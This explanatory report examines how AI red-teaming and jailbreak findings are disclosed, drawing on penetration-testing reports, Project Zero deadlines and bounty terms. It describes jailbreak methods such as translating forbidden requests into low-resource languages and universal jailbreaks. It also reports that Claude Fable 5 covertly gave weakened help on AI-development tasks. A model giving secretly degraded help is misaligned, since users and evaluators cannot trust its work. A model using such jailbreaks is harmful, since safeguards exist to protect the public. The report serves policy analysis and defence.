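In simulations using 45 versions of the instructions from five real exercises, the success rate was 21.7 percent with worked examples and 14.4 percent without them. It was 15.1 percent with definitions of harm and 18.7 percent without them. Because the examples and definitions came with particular source texts, other features of those five texts may explain part of these differences.

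The evidence about subject matter is stronger, because the researchers assigned the subjects themselves. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Differences between two reports on different models could therefore come almost as much from the harms tested as from the models. How precisely the instructions name the harm can matter too. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only 5.3 percent when they named a specific example, such as making a particular poison. A developer that published only the second figure would make the model look better protected against physical harm than it is.

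Publishing the exact wording of the instructions would let outsiders see immediately how exercises differ. Where that is too risky, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing the instructions by features such as length, subject and use of examples. A description like "About 200 words on physical harm in general, with two worked examples" would give an attacker almost no help, and readers would know not to compare the result with one from a very different exercise.

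### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Outsiders who test a commercial model also need to know when a safeguard is interfering with the test. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. In one paragraph of the 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened help with some cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users would not know when this was happening. The methods included modifying the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which alter the model's internal activity, according to the original wording quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi).

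Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies AI evaluation, objected that an evaluator could not tell an inability from a block. Suppose an evaluator sets 50 tasks in AI development. The safeguard leaves 20 of them alone, and the model completes 16. It interferes with the other 30, and the model completes 6. The evaluator sees 22 successes out of 50 and reports that the model can do 44 percent of such work. If the interference were visible, the evaluator could report 16 out of 20 for the unaffected tasks and treat the other 30 as a test of the safeguard. (The 80 percent on unaffected tasks might not carry over to the rest, which could be harder.)

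Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. That may reassure ordinary users, but it doesn't help someone evaluating AI research skills, because their questions are the kind that trigger the safeguard.

After heavy criticism, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remains, but flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice each time.

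Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in general terms, but Kapoor's objection still applied because evaluators needed to know which of their requests it had affected. Still, the paragraph disclosing the safeguard allowed critics to find the problem within hours. Without it, outsiders would have had only some unexplained poor answers to go on. The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) no longer contains the paragraph, but a changelog dated 11 June records that the company replaced it.

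The same release shows why a failed reproduction does not necessarily mean the published result was wrong. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to a few trusted partners without some of the safeguards. Mythos 5 scores far above the older Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity tests, but Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards pass such requests to that model. A member of the public who tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 scores on Fable 5 would fail, even if the published scores were correct. Similarly, an attack that no longer works may have worked when its discoverers reported it, before the developer changed the model or added a filter.

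### The unpublished government exercise of 2024

Outsiders can't attempt a reproduction if the whole report stays private. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organization. The targets included Meta's Llama model and Synthesia's video avatar generator. One participant recalls in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that the organizers invited the 30 best scorers from a first round of more than 500 people.

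The testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. In a later post, *unofficial publication*, the same participant wrote that the group's report on its attacks never came out. The participant noted that this was in January 2025 (the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency) and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the only explanations come from unnamed sources. None involves a trade secret or a danger to the public.

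The figure of 139 is hard to interpret without the report, because readers don't know how many attempts it took, how the 139 divide among the systems, or what counted as a separate method. In one reported example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. This resembles the Scots Gaelic attack, but without the replies, outsiders can't check whether Llama's information was any more useful than GPT-4's advice on bombs.

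The companies' representatives attended the exercise, so they may have learned of their own flaws, but other developers had no report to learn from. NIST did publish a different report from the same programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organizations. Its test scenarios are called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

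The Arlington testers also tried out NIST's framework for generative AI risks, and they reportedly found some of its categories too vaguely defined to be useful. NIST could have published that criticism without helping attackers, and other users of the framework would have learned of the problem sooner.

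## How penetration-testing reports are cut down for outside readers

Computer security firms had to decide what to show outsiders long before AI developers did. In a penetration test, skilled people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find out how far a real intruder could get. They use vulnerability scanners, which check each machine for known flaws, usually within minutes, but they do most of the work by hand over days or weeks. Their full report amounts to instructions for breaking into the client's system, so most outsiders get a much shorter version.

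### From the contract to the retest

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out the process for NIST, which still lists that edition. The PCI Security Standards Council wrote its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) for businesses that handle payment cards. That guidance covers version 3.2 of the Council's security standard, which is now at version 4.0.1. According to Strike's *PCI DSS penetration testing*, the newer version requires a test at least every 12 months and after any significant change, and a repeat test after fixes.

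Before the test, the client and the testers agree on rules of engagement. Scarfone and colleagues say these should cover which systems the testers may attack, which are too important to risk, and what the testers may do. The PCI Security Standards Council makes the client responsible for defining the scope, but recommends checking with the testers that nothing is missing.

The client and testers may also agree on when to stop. In one of the Council's worked examples, a clothing retailer and its testers agree to end the test if a tester extracts data from either of two databases or gains the ability to run commands on a web server. A short list of findings from such a test could mean that the system has few flaws, or that the testers met one of these conditions early and stopped.

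Scarfone and colleagues say testers should keep a log as they work, recording the time, tool and commands for every test. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Reporting*, an outline of what a report should contain, covers failures as well as successes, including the machines that the testers could not break into and the share of phishing attacks that failed. Readers of such a report can compare the successes with the number of attempts, which AI reports often leave out.

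Each finding needs enough detail for somebody else to check it. In its *Penetration Testing Guidelines* for suppliers, Google asks for a severity rating, the likely impact, clear steps to reproduce the flaw, and screenshots or other evidence where applicable. Volkis, a testing firm, tells its staff to write descriptions that would let a skilled reader duplicate their work. Testers usually score severity with CVSS, a public scoring system, and the PCI Security Standards Council wants them to explain any score they adjust. In *Every part of the report does a job*, a sales page, the American security firm Trail of Bits recommends scoring difficulty separately, because an easy attack that does moderate damage may deserve attention before a devastating one that hardly anyone could carry out.

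Once the client has fixed the flaws, the testers test again. Scarfone and colleagues write that testers can verify a fix only by running a "mirror copy" of the original test. The retest report gives the dates of both tests, the original findings and the new results. A client may instead "accept the risk", which means knowingly leaving a flaw in place. Google tells its suppliers not to do this with high- or critical-severity flaws.

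### What each reader receives

One test can produce several documents.

| Document | Usual readers | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical report | The client's engineers, and a few customers or regulators under a confidentiality agreement | Steps, evidence, severity and advice for every finding | Most of the raw logs, which the tester may keep |
| Management summary | The client's executives | The purpose, the overall risk, the main causes and what to fix first | The steps for repeating an attack |
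| Redacted report | Customers who need more than a letter | Parts of the full report | Whatever the client considers too sensitive |
| Attestation letter | Customers in general | Who tested what, when and how, often with a summary of results | Attack steps, screenshots and network details |

Agency, a company that sells penetration tests, advises clients to send customers an attestation letter by default. It treats the redacted report as a middle step and reserves the full report for large deals and regulators that need it. Packetlabs' *Penetration Testing Letters of Attestation* explains that sharing a full report widely can create new risks. Some letters, such as Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary*, describe which tests took place and what they covered but give no details of any findings.

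A customer with enough bargaining power can get more information. Google, for example, wants technical details so that it can assess each risk for itself. If a supplier's report leaves any of Google's main questions open, the company asks for a letter in which the testing firm answers them in full.

Pen Test Partners' *Attestation of Penetration Testing of ZTNA Solution Security Review* (2025) is a typical letter, about a remote-access product made by the security company Sophos. It gives the dates of the test (17 to 27 February 2025), the four areas covered, the general methods, and the number of findings at each severity (one high, four medium and six low). Customers learn that an outside attacker could not readily have exploited anything the testers found, but not what the high-risk flaw was or whether Sophos fixed it.

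The letter also reports no findings in the networking and web tests, "making the solution appropriately secured". Customers can't judge that strong conclusion without knowing how much work went into those tests. The letter names two consultants and its dates span nine working days, so they could have spent up to 18 person-days on all four areas, or far fewer. Still, an outside firm has vouched for the scope and the counts, which is better evidence than the seller's own assurance.

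### A full report in public

Some clients allow the whole report to be published. In 2025 Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta's servers can't read them, but an AI model needs the plain text to summarize them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that Meta therefore runs the model inside protected hardware that is supposed to keep even Meta out. The review focused more on the system's security than on the model's behaviour.

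The public report *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) names the six consultants and describes their access, which included the full source code and the running machines. It reports 12 engineer-weeks of work: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. A reader who had only the names and dates, as in the Sophos letter, might have guessed 24 engineer-weeks, since six people could have worked for four weeks each.

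Each of the 28 findings has its own entry, including those that Meta had not fixed. The consultants came back in April and May 2025 to check the fixes, and the report gives the results by severity:

| Severity | Unresolved | Partially resolved | Resolved | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Medium | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
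| Total | 8 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

An appendix covers the fixes in detail and includes Meta's responses on the 12 findings that it had not fully resolved.

Readers can use this table to check other accounts of the test. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before it released the feature, but at the last fix review, eight were unresolved and two of the most severe were only partially resolved. Meta may have fixed more of them later, or "addressed" may include a decision to leave a flaw alone. A reader with only an attestation letter would have had no reason to question CyberInsider's account.

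Hess and colleagues also list what they did not examine. They left out other companies' software, such as the firmware of the AMD and NVIDIA chips. They attempted no physical tampering, even though the attackers they had in mind were Meta insiders with physical access to the machines. Readers know about this large gap only because the consultants disclosed it.

The public does not get the code. Meta planned to release the finished software images, but nobody outside can rebuild them from public sources. Hess and colleagues reported this as a separate finding because it makes full public verification difficult. Readers who follow the consultants' reasoning in detail still cannot repeat the review. The consultants recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay before releasing each new image. If an embargo or other obligation prevented this, they recommended that an independent reviewer examine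 the changes and publicly attest to the result.

Meta also hired a different firm, NCC Group, to review the part of the system that summarizes messages. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings from 115 person-days of work. It marks 16 as fixed, one as not fixed and four as "risk accepted". Trail of Bits had reported more findings from about 60 person-days, plus five person-days for checking fixes. The number of findings is a poor measure of effort, because the two scopes differed somewhat and one firm may count as three findings what another counts as one.

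Both firms found that Meta's handling of encryption keys could have let insiders target particular users, and both report that Meta fixed the problem. Readers can compare the reviews this way because each firm described its findings individually. From two attestation letters, they would have learned only that one firm counted 28 problems and the other 21.

### The client's control over the result

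The WhatsApp reports are unusually open, and they are public because Meta agreed. Trail of Bits publishes the reports that its clients "clear for release". A client with an embarrassing report can keep it private, so nobody can use the firm's public catalogue to estimate how often tests go badly. Scarfone and colleagues note that the client's lawyers may also require outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements. (AI developers have comparable control over what the evaluators they hire may publish.)

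The client influences the result well before publication. In the PCI Security Standards Council's example of the clothing retailer, the testers found that an attacker could take the website offline and that a backup site lacked intrusion protection. The Council calls both serious issues for a retailer. But neither threatened card data in a way that the Council's standard covers, so the retailer could get a "clean report" without fixing them. A customer who heard that the report was clean would have to know what the standard covers to realize that the testers might still have found serious problems.

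Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators sometimes tighten a system's settings before a test and restore the old ones afterwards, and suggest occasional unannounced tests. An AI developer could likewise make its filters stricter while outsiders are testing.

The client pays for the report, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard recommends ending it "on a positive note". That is reasonable when the report is meant to encourage an engineering team, but outsiders who read only the conclusion should allow for the positive tone.

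The client's influence has limits. Testing firms have reputations to protect, and Google advises its suppliers to change testers every two or three years. The PCI Security Standards Council's checklist for readers includes evidence that the testers are independent of the managers who run the system. None of this gives an outsider a right to see an unfavourable report.

### When the target is a model

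Much software responds the same way each time it receives the same input, with exceptions such as bugs that depend on split-second timing, so a single retest can help show whether a fix worked. A single retest of a model can mislead because its answers vary. If an attack works one time in 20 and the fix does nothing, a tester who repeats the attack once still has a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail. It takes 59 independent tries to bring the chance of seeing only failures below 5 percent. When a report calls a model's flaw "fixed", readers therefore also need the success rates before and after the fix, and the number of tries behind each.

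Repeating the original attack word for word can also be too easy a test. If the developer has only blocked that wording, the attack will fail every time, while a paraphrase may still work. Software has a milder form of this problem. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that finding a flaw in one part of an application may not reveal the same flaw elsewhere, but engineers can search the code for the faulty pattern, and Trail of Bits gives its clients search rules for this. Engineers have no comparable way to list every phrasing that will get past a model's safeguards. A retest of a model should therefore include the original attack, to check the reported flaw, and new variants, to check the underlying weakness.

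Printing the steps of an attack on a model is also riskier than printing those of a software attack, even after a fix, because the same prompt may still work on other developers' models. Translating forbidden requests, for example, reportedly worked on GPT-4 and later on Llama. Software flaws can affect many products too. One of the WhatsApp findings was that the system used unpatched versions of two common encryption libraries, but the flaws were already in a public list, where other users of the libraries could check whether they needed to update. No such list exists for attacks that work by persuasion, and some developers may never have tried them on their own models.

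Most of the other habits could carry over to AI with small changes:

- **Effort.** Trail of Bits puts the person-weeks on the cover and calls this the most important number for weighing a finding. For a model, the number of automated tries belongs beside it.
- **Untested areas.** An AI report could list the languages, tools and types of input that nobody tried. This would rarely help an attacker much.
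- **Changes of plan.** The Penetration Testing Execution Standard requires testers to list any objectives that changed during the test. An AI developer that dropped a category of questions halfway through would have to disclose it.
- **Status.** Every finding gets a severity and a status, even if its details stay private. A model's developer would need a label for "less frequent than before", which will probably be the most common outcome.
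- **A letter from the testers.** When the details are too dangerous to publish, the testers can still sign a statement of the scope, the effort and the number of findings at each severity.

The PCI Security Standards Council recommends that penetration testers keep their screenshots and raw output for a time and provide them on request to the client and anyone else the rules of engagement authorize, although its standard did not require this in 2017. Keeping the evidence may matter even more for AI models than for ordinary software, where an investigator can often reinstall the old version and trigger the flaw again. If a developer withdraws a model that only it could run, the transcripts may be the only remaining proof that an attack worked.

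## How coordinated disclosure delays details instead of deleting them

A penetration tester works for one client, who can keep the report private permanently. But when a flaw is in software that millions of people use, all of them eventually need to know about it. Publishing the flaw immediately would also tell attackers about it before the vendor (the company or volunteers who make the software) has had time to write a fix. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public later.

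The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the affected parties share it, and disclosing flaws and their remedies to the public.

### From private report to technical detail

Two international standards cover the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, including receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work. CERT/CC has adapted ISO/IEC 30111 into phases that run from discovery to the installation of a fix. Suppose a researcher discovers that a doctored photo can take over any phone that opens it in a popular app.

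1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the vendor the steps to reproduce the flaw. When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, it prefers security email addresses or private GitHub reports and avoids public bug trackers by default, according to OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor replies, confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is. If nobody replies, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
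3. **Fix.** The vendor writes and tests a patch.
4. **Embargo.** From the first report onwards, everyone who knows the details keeps them private until the patch is ready or a deadline arrives.
5. **Public advisory.** The vendor names the affected versions, rates the severity and tells users to update.
6. **Technical detail.** The researcher explains how the flaw works, often with code that demonstrates it. Some researchers wait a few weeks after the patch so that users can install it.

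At the fifth step, readers know about as much as they would from a good attestation letter. After the sixth, anyone with an old copy of the app can repeat the test and check whether the advisory described the flaw fairly.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which is a flaw's number in a public catalogue, connects the stages of disclosure. An authorized organization can reserve a number while the details are secret, and the public record stays almost blank until that organization fills it in. For example, CVE-2026-5194 identifies a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let attackers forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone who saw that number in a vendor's notes before the details were published could look it up afterwards and know they were reading about the same flaw.

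A blank CVE record is weak evidence on its own. It shows that somebody asked for a number, but not that the flaw is serious, and some reserved numbers are never used. CVE numbers also don't match flaws one to one. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws found by its models lists two CVE numbers for a single flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program.

### Project Zero's deadlines

The best-known deadlines come from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. It gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and in early 2015 it caused controversy by publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. It then added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

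From 2021 Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. If the vendor patched the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, it published on day 90. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule on 13 November 2026. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the vendor has patched the flaw. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

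| Vendor releases a patch | Details public under 90+30 | Full 90 (current) | Full 60 (2027) | Full 30 (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

The day 47 and day 83 examples under the old rule come from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. For now, details stay secret longer than they used to if the vendor patches before day 60, and for less time if it patches later.

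Silvanovich gives two main reasons for dropping the 30 days. Attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait created "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed. It will still record whether a flaw is fixed, but that won't affect the publication date. Exceptions remain for flaws that attackers are already using, for details that are already public and for vendors that ask for earlier publication. The team may also make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

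An earlier change matters more to anyone reading during an embargo. In July 2025, Project Zero announced that it would publish the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of each report, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The main aim was to alert companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, because their customers aren't protected until those companies pass on the patch. For example, Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

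Although such an entry is only one line long, readers learn from it that a finding exists, which product it concerns and when they should see the rest, so they would notice if 28 January passed without publication. This removes the uncertainty that lets sellers hide bad news in Dye's model, where outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose.

### The case for and against a fixed deadline

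Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret for years by never fixing it. Users would not know to switch off the affected feature, and somebody else might find the flaw in the meantime. Silvanovich argues that AI models have made such rediscovery more likely. She also rejects longer deadlines for less serious flaws, because severity affects the damage attackers can do but not how likely they are to find the flaw.

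The vendors Project Zero consulted worried most that a sudden cut in the deadline would expose flaws before they had learned to fix them quickly enough. They also feared that engineers would neglect worse flaws to work on those with deadlines, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the date would stop trying. Project Zero is shortening the period in stages partly for these reasons. Volunteers who handle dozens of reports in their spare time can't do much within a 30-day deadline. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI.

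The measured effects on patching times are mixed. Vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of Project Zero's reports within 90 days by 2020, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*, but nobody knows how many they would have fixed in that time anyway. In January 2020 the team began waiting the full 90 days even when a vendor patched early, partly in the hope of faster patches. It did not see a significant shift in patch development times, according to Vumetric's *Google Project Zero Cuts Bug Disclosure Timeline to a 30-Day Grace Period* (2021). The rule of November 2026 is essentially the same, so any new effect will probably come from the shorter periods that follow.

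Publication seems to hurry vendors. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But disclosure also lets attackers read the details. The benefit to readers is easier to establish than the benefit to patching, because with a fixed date they know when they will be able to check a claim.

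### Flaws in AI models

This process assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw, and many AI developers say they can't, at least not completely. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. The companies that mentioned AI flaws readily accepted reports of conventional damage, such as one customer reading another's data. Only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them.

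Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", OpenAI said that such problems can't be fixed directly, and Meta said that some can't be reproduced consistently. If publication has to wait for a complete fix, it may never happen.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute this. Both work in AI safety research, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, because blocking a reported attack is much easier than removing the weakness behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques to find universal jailbreaks, which work across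 many kinds of harmful request. It found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models.

A researcher and a developer could avoid the problem by agreeing to end the embargo when the attack's success rate falls below a set level or after a set number of days, whichever comes first. If the exact prompt still worked then, they could publish a general description instead. Some findings may never be safe to release in full, but they could still announce on a fixed date that the flaw exists.

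The other difficulty is that one jailbreak may work on models from several developers. In 2025, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a system for third-party flaw disclosure. The proposal built on earlier arguments for legally protecting good-faith researchers and for covering safety problems as well as security ones, and on an exercise with hundreds of red-teamers at the hacker conference DEF CON. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a reporting tool. It keeps the broad definition of a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

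Before building the tool, they compared 12 existing reporting systems. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations, and three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had anywhere from 7 to 53 fields, so a researcher whose attack worked on five models might have to describe it five times in different ways. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. (Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public information on how much members of the Frontier Model Forum use their 2025 agreement to share jailbreaks.)

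To report an AI flaw with FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in six to about 30 fields. The tool produces a machine-readable file and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should receive it, but does not store the report. When Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched the demonstration version on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Even if it could reach every organization, somebody would still have to negotiate a publication date with each affected developer.

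### Bounties with confidentiality terms

Some developers pay outsiders for jailbreaks. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that produced answers that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company graded their work against undisclosed criteria.

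Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Anthropic's terms barred participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. These terms are closer to deletion than to delay, because they have no end date and still apply after a flaw is fixed. They also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If no jailbreaks from a bounty are ever published, readers can't tell whether every attempt failed or the agreements kept the successful ones secret.

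It is easy to defend keeping a working method for getting weapons advice secret, but harder to defend withholding the number of valid submissions or the time each fix took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let the agreements cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long each developer takes to fix them.

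Anthropic already has a more open channel, though only for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It set the channel up after the US government cut off access to the model over an alleged jailbreak of that kind. Anyone can submit, without payment or a confidentiality agreement, and can tell other affected developers and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. In its terms on the bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic similarly supports researchers' right to publish but tells them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company confirms in writing. Anthropic therefore controls the date, unlike a vendor that receives a report from Project Zero.

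Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

### Flaws that AI models find in other people's software

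AI developers also have flaws to disclose to others, because their models now find thousands of them in software that other people maintain. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that OpenAI set out a five-stage plan for handling such flaws in October 2026, in which the maintainers decide who learns about them first.

Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", but named only one CVE that the model had discovered, as VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out. Anthropic had also signed confidentiality agreements with the partners that used the model. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, the partners had asked for the agreements, and Anthropic later loosened them. The dashboard gave outsiders more to go on. These were its figures on 2 November 2026:

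| Stage | Findings | Who could confirm the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 | Anthropic |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The maintainers, each for their own project |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | The maintainers, each for their own project |
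| Patched | 629 | Anyone, once Anthropic names the flaw |

The dashboard lists 5,087 findings as "disclosed", meaning that Anthropic had told the maintainers, not the public. Only about 12 percent of them had patches. The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, including flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Readers can't apply that rate to all 37,966 candidates, because the firms didn't review a random sample. The rate also excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the firms' review.

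Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating 88 percent of the time. But of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, the firms lowered the ratings of 132, or 44 percent, and put 14 of those in the lowest category. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic publishes the full comparison. Its November update also lowered three totals from the month before, after the company realized that many of its reports were duplicates. *About this dashboard* explains the correction.

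Anthropic's public list shows more about each flaw as disclosure proceeds. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer about a flaw, the list shows only a date and a hash commitment, a code computed from the secret report that would expose any later change to it. After that, the list adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends, usually with Anthropic's analysis. So for most of the 5,087 flaws, an outsider could not yet check that the flaw was real.

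Anthropic's disclosure policy set a 90-day deadline, but in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) the company acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after that deadline. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, and it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days.

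Anthropic and Project Zero responded differently to the same speed-up. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait between a patch and the full technical details, which Project Zero now considers pointless. It also varies the deadline by severity and allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. This flexibility suits volunteer maintainers, and Anthropic promises not to send a project large numbers of reports without first trying to agree on a pace. But every exception makes the publication date less certain. The shorter deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects.

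## How details are judged too dangerous to publish

An embargo works when the danger is temporary. But a correct answer to a question about making a weapon stays correct after the developer stops its model from giving it, so waiting doesn't make the answer safer to publish. Somebody has to decide whether the public should see it at all.

### Weighing one detail

Suppose testers discover that a chatbot can look at a photo of a popular hotel-room safe and explain how to open it without the code. Before publishing the explanation, they would ask who could use it, and the answer is anyone alone in a room with the safe. They would also check what those people could already find. If a locksmith's video shows the same trick, the chatbot's version adds only convenience, but a new trick could let an unskilled guest steal from the safe. The harm is limited to the theft of items small enough to fit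 inside. Hotels need to know which safes to replace, but not how the trick works.

The extra harm from publication is roughly

people who would try × rise in their chance of success × harm per success

If 1,000 people would try to steal from hotel safes, and the explanation raises their chance of success from 5 to 25 percent, publishing it leads to 200 extra thefts. Publishing might still be right, because some thieves may already know the trick, and if the publicity made hotels replace their safes in time to prevent 300 thefts, there would be fewer thefts overall. But if a private warning to the hotels would also prevent those 300, the testers should send the warning and withhold the explanation.

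The information people already have access to includes the answers other AI models give. Publishing a model's answer therefore adds little if a model that anyone can download gives the same one.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board supported unrestricted publication except where somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk to public health and safety, or where the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The words "directly" and "near-term" exclude from the first exception most knowledge that would help an attacker only after years of further work.

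### Information hazards and the objection to secrecy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced terms for these judgments. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Publishing a model's reply to a red-team attack therefore creates this risk only if the reply contains true information. If GPT-4's advice on bombs in the Scots Gaelic attack was as empty as the later replies, printing all of it would have created almost no information hazard.

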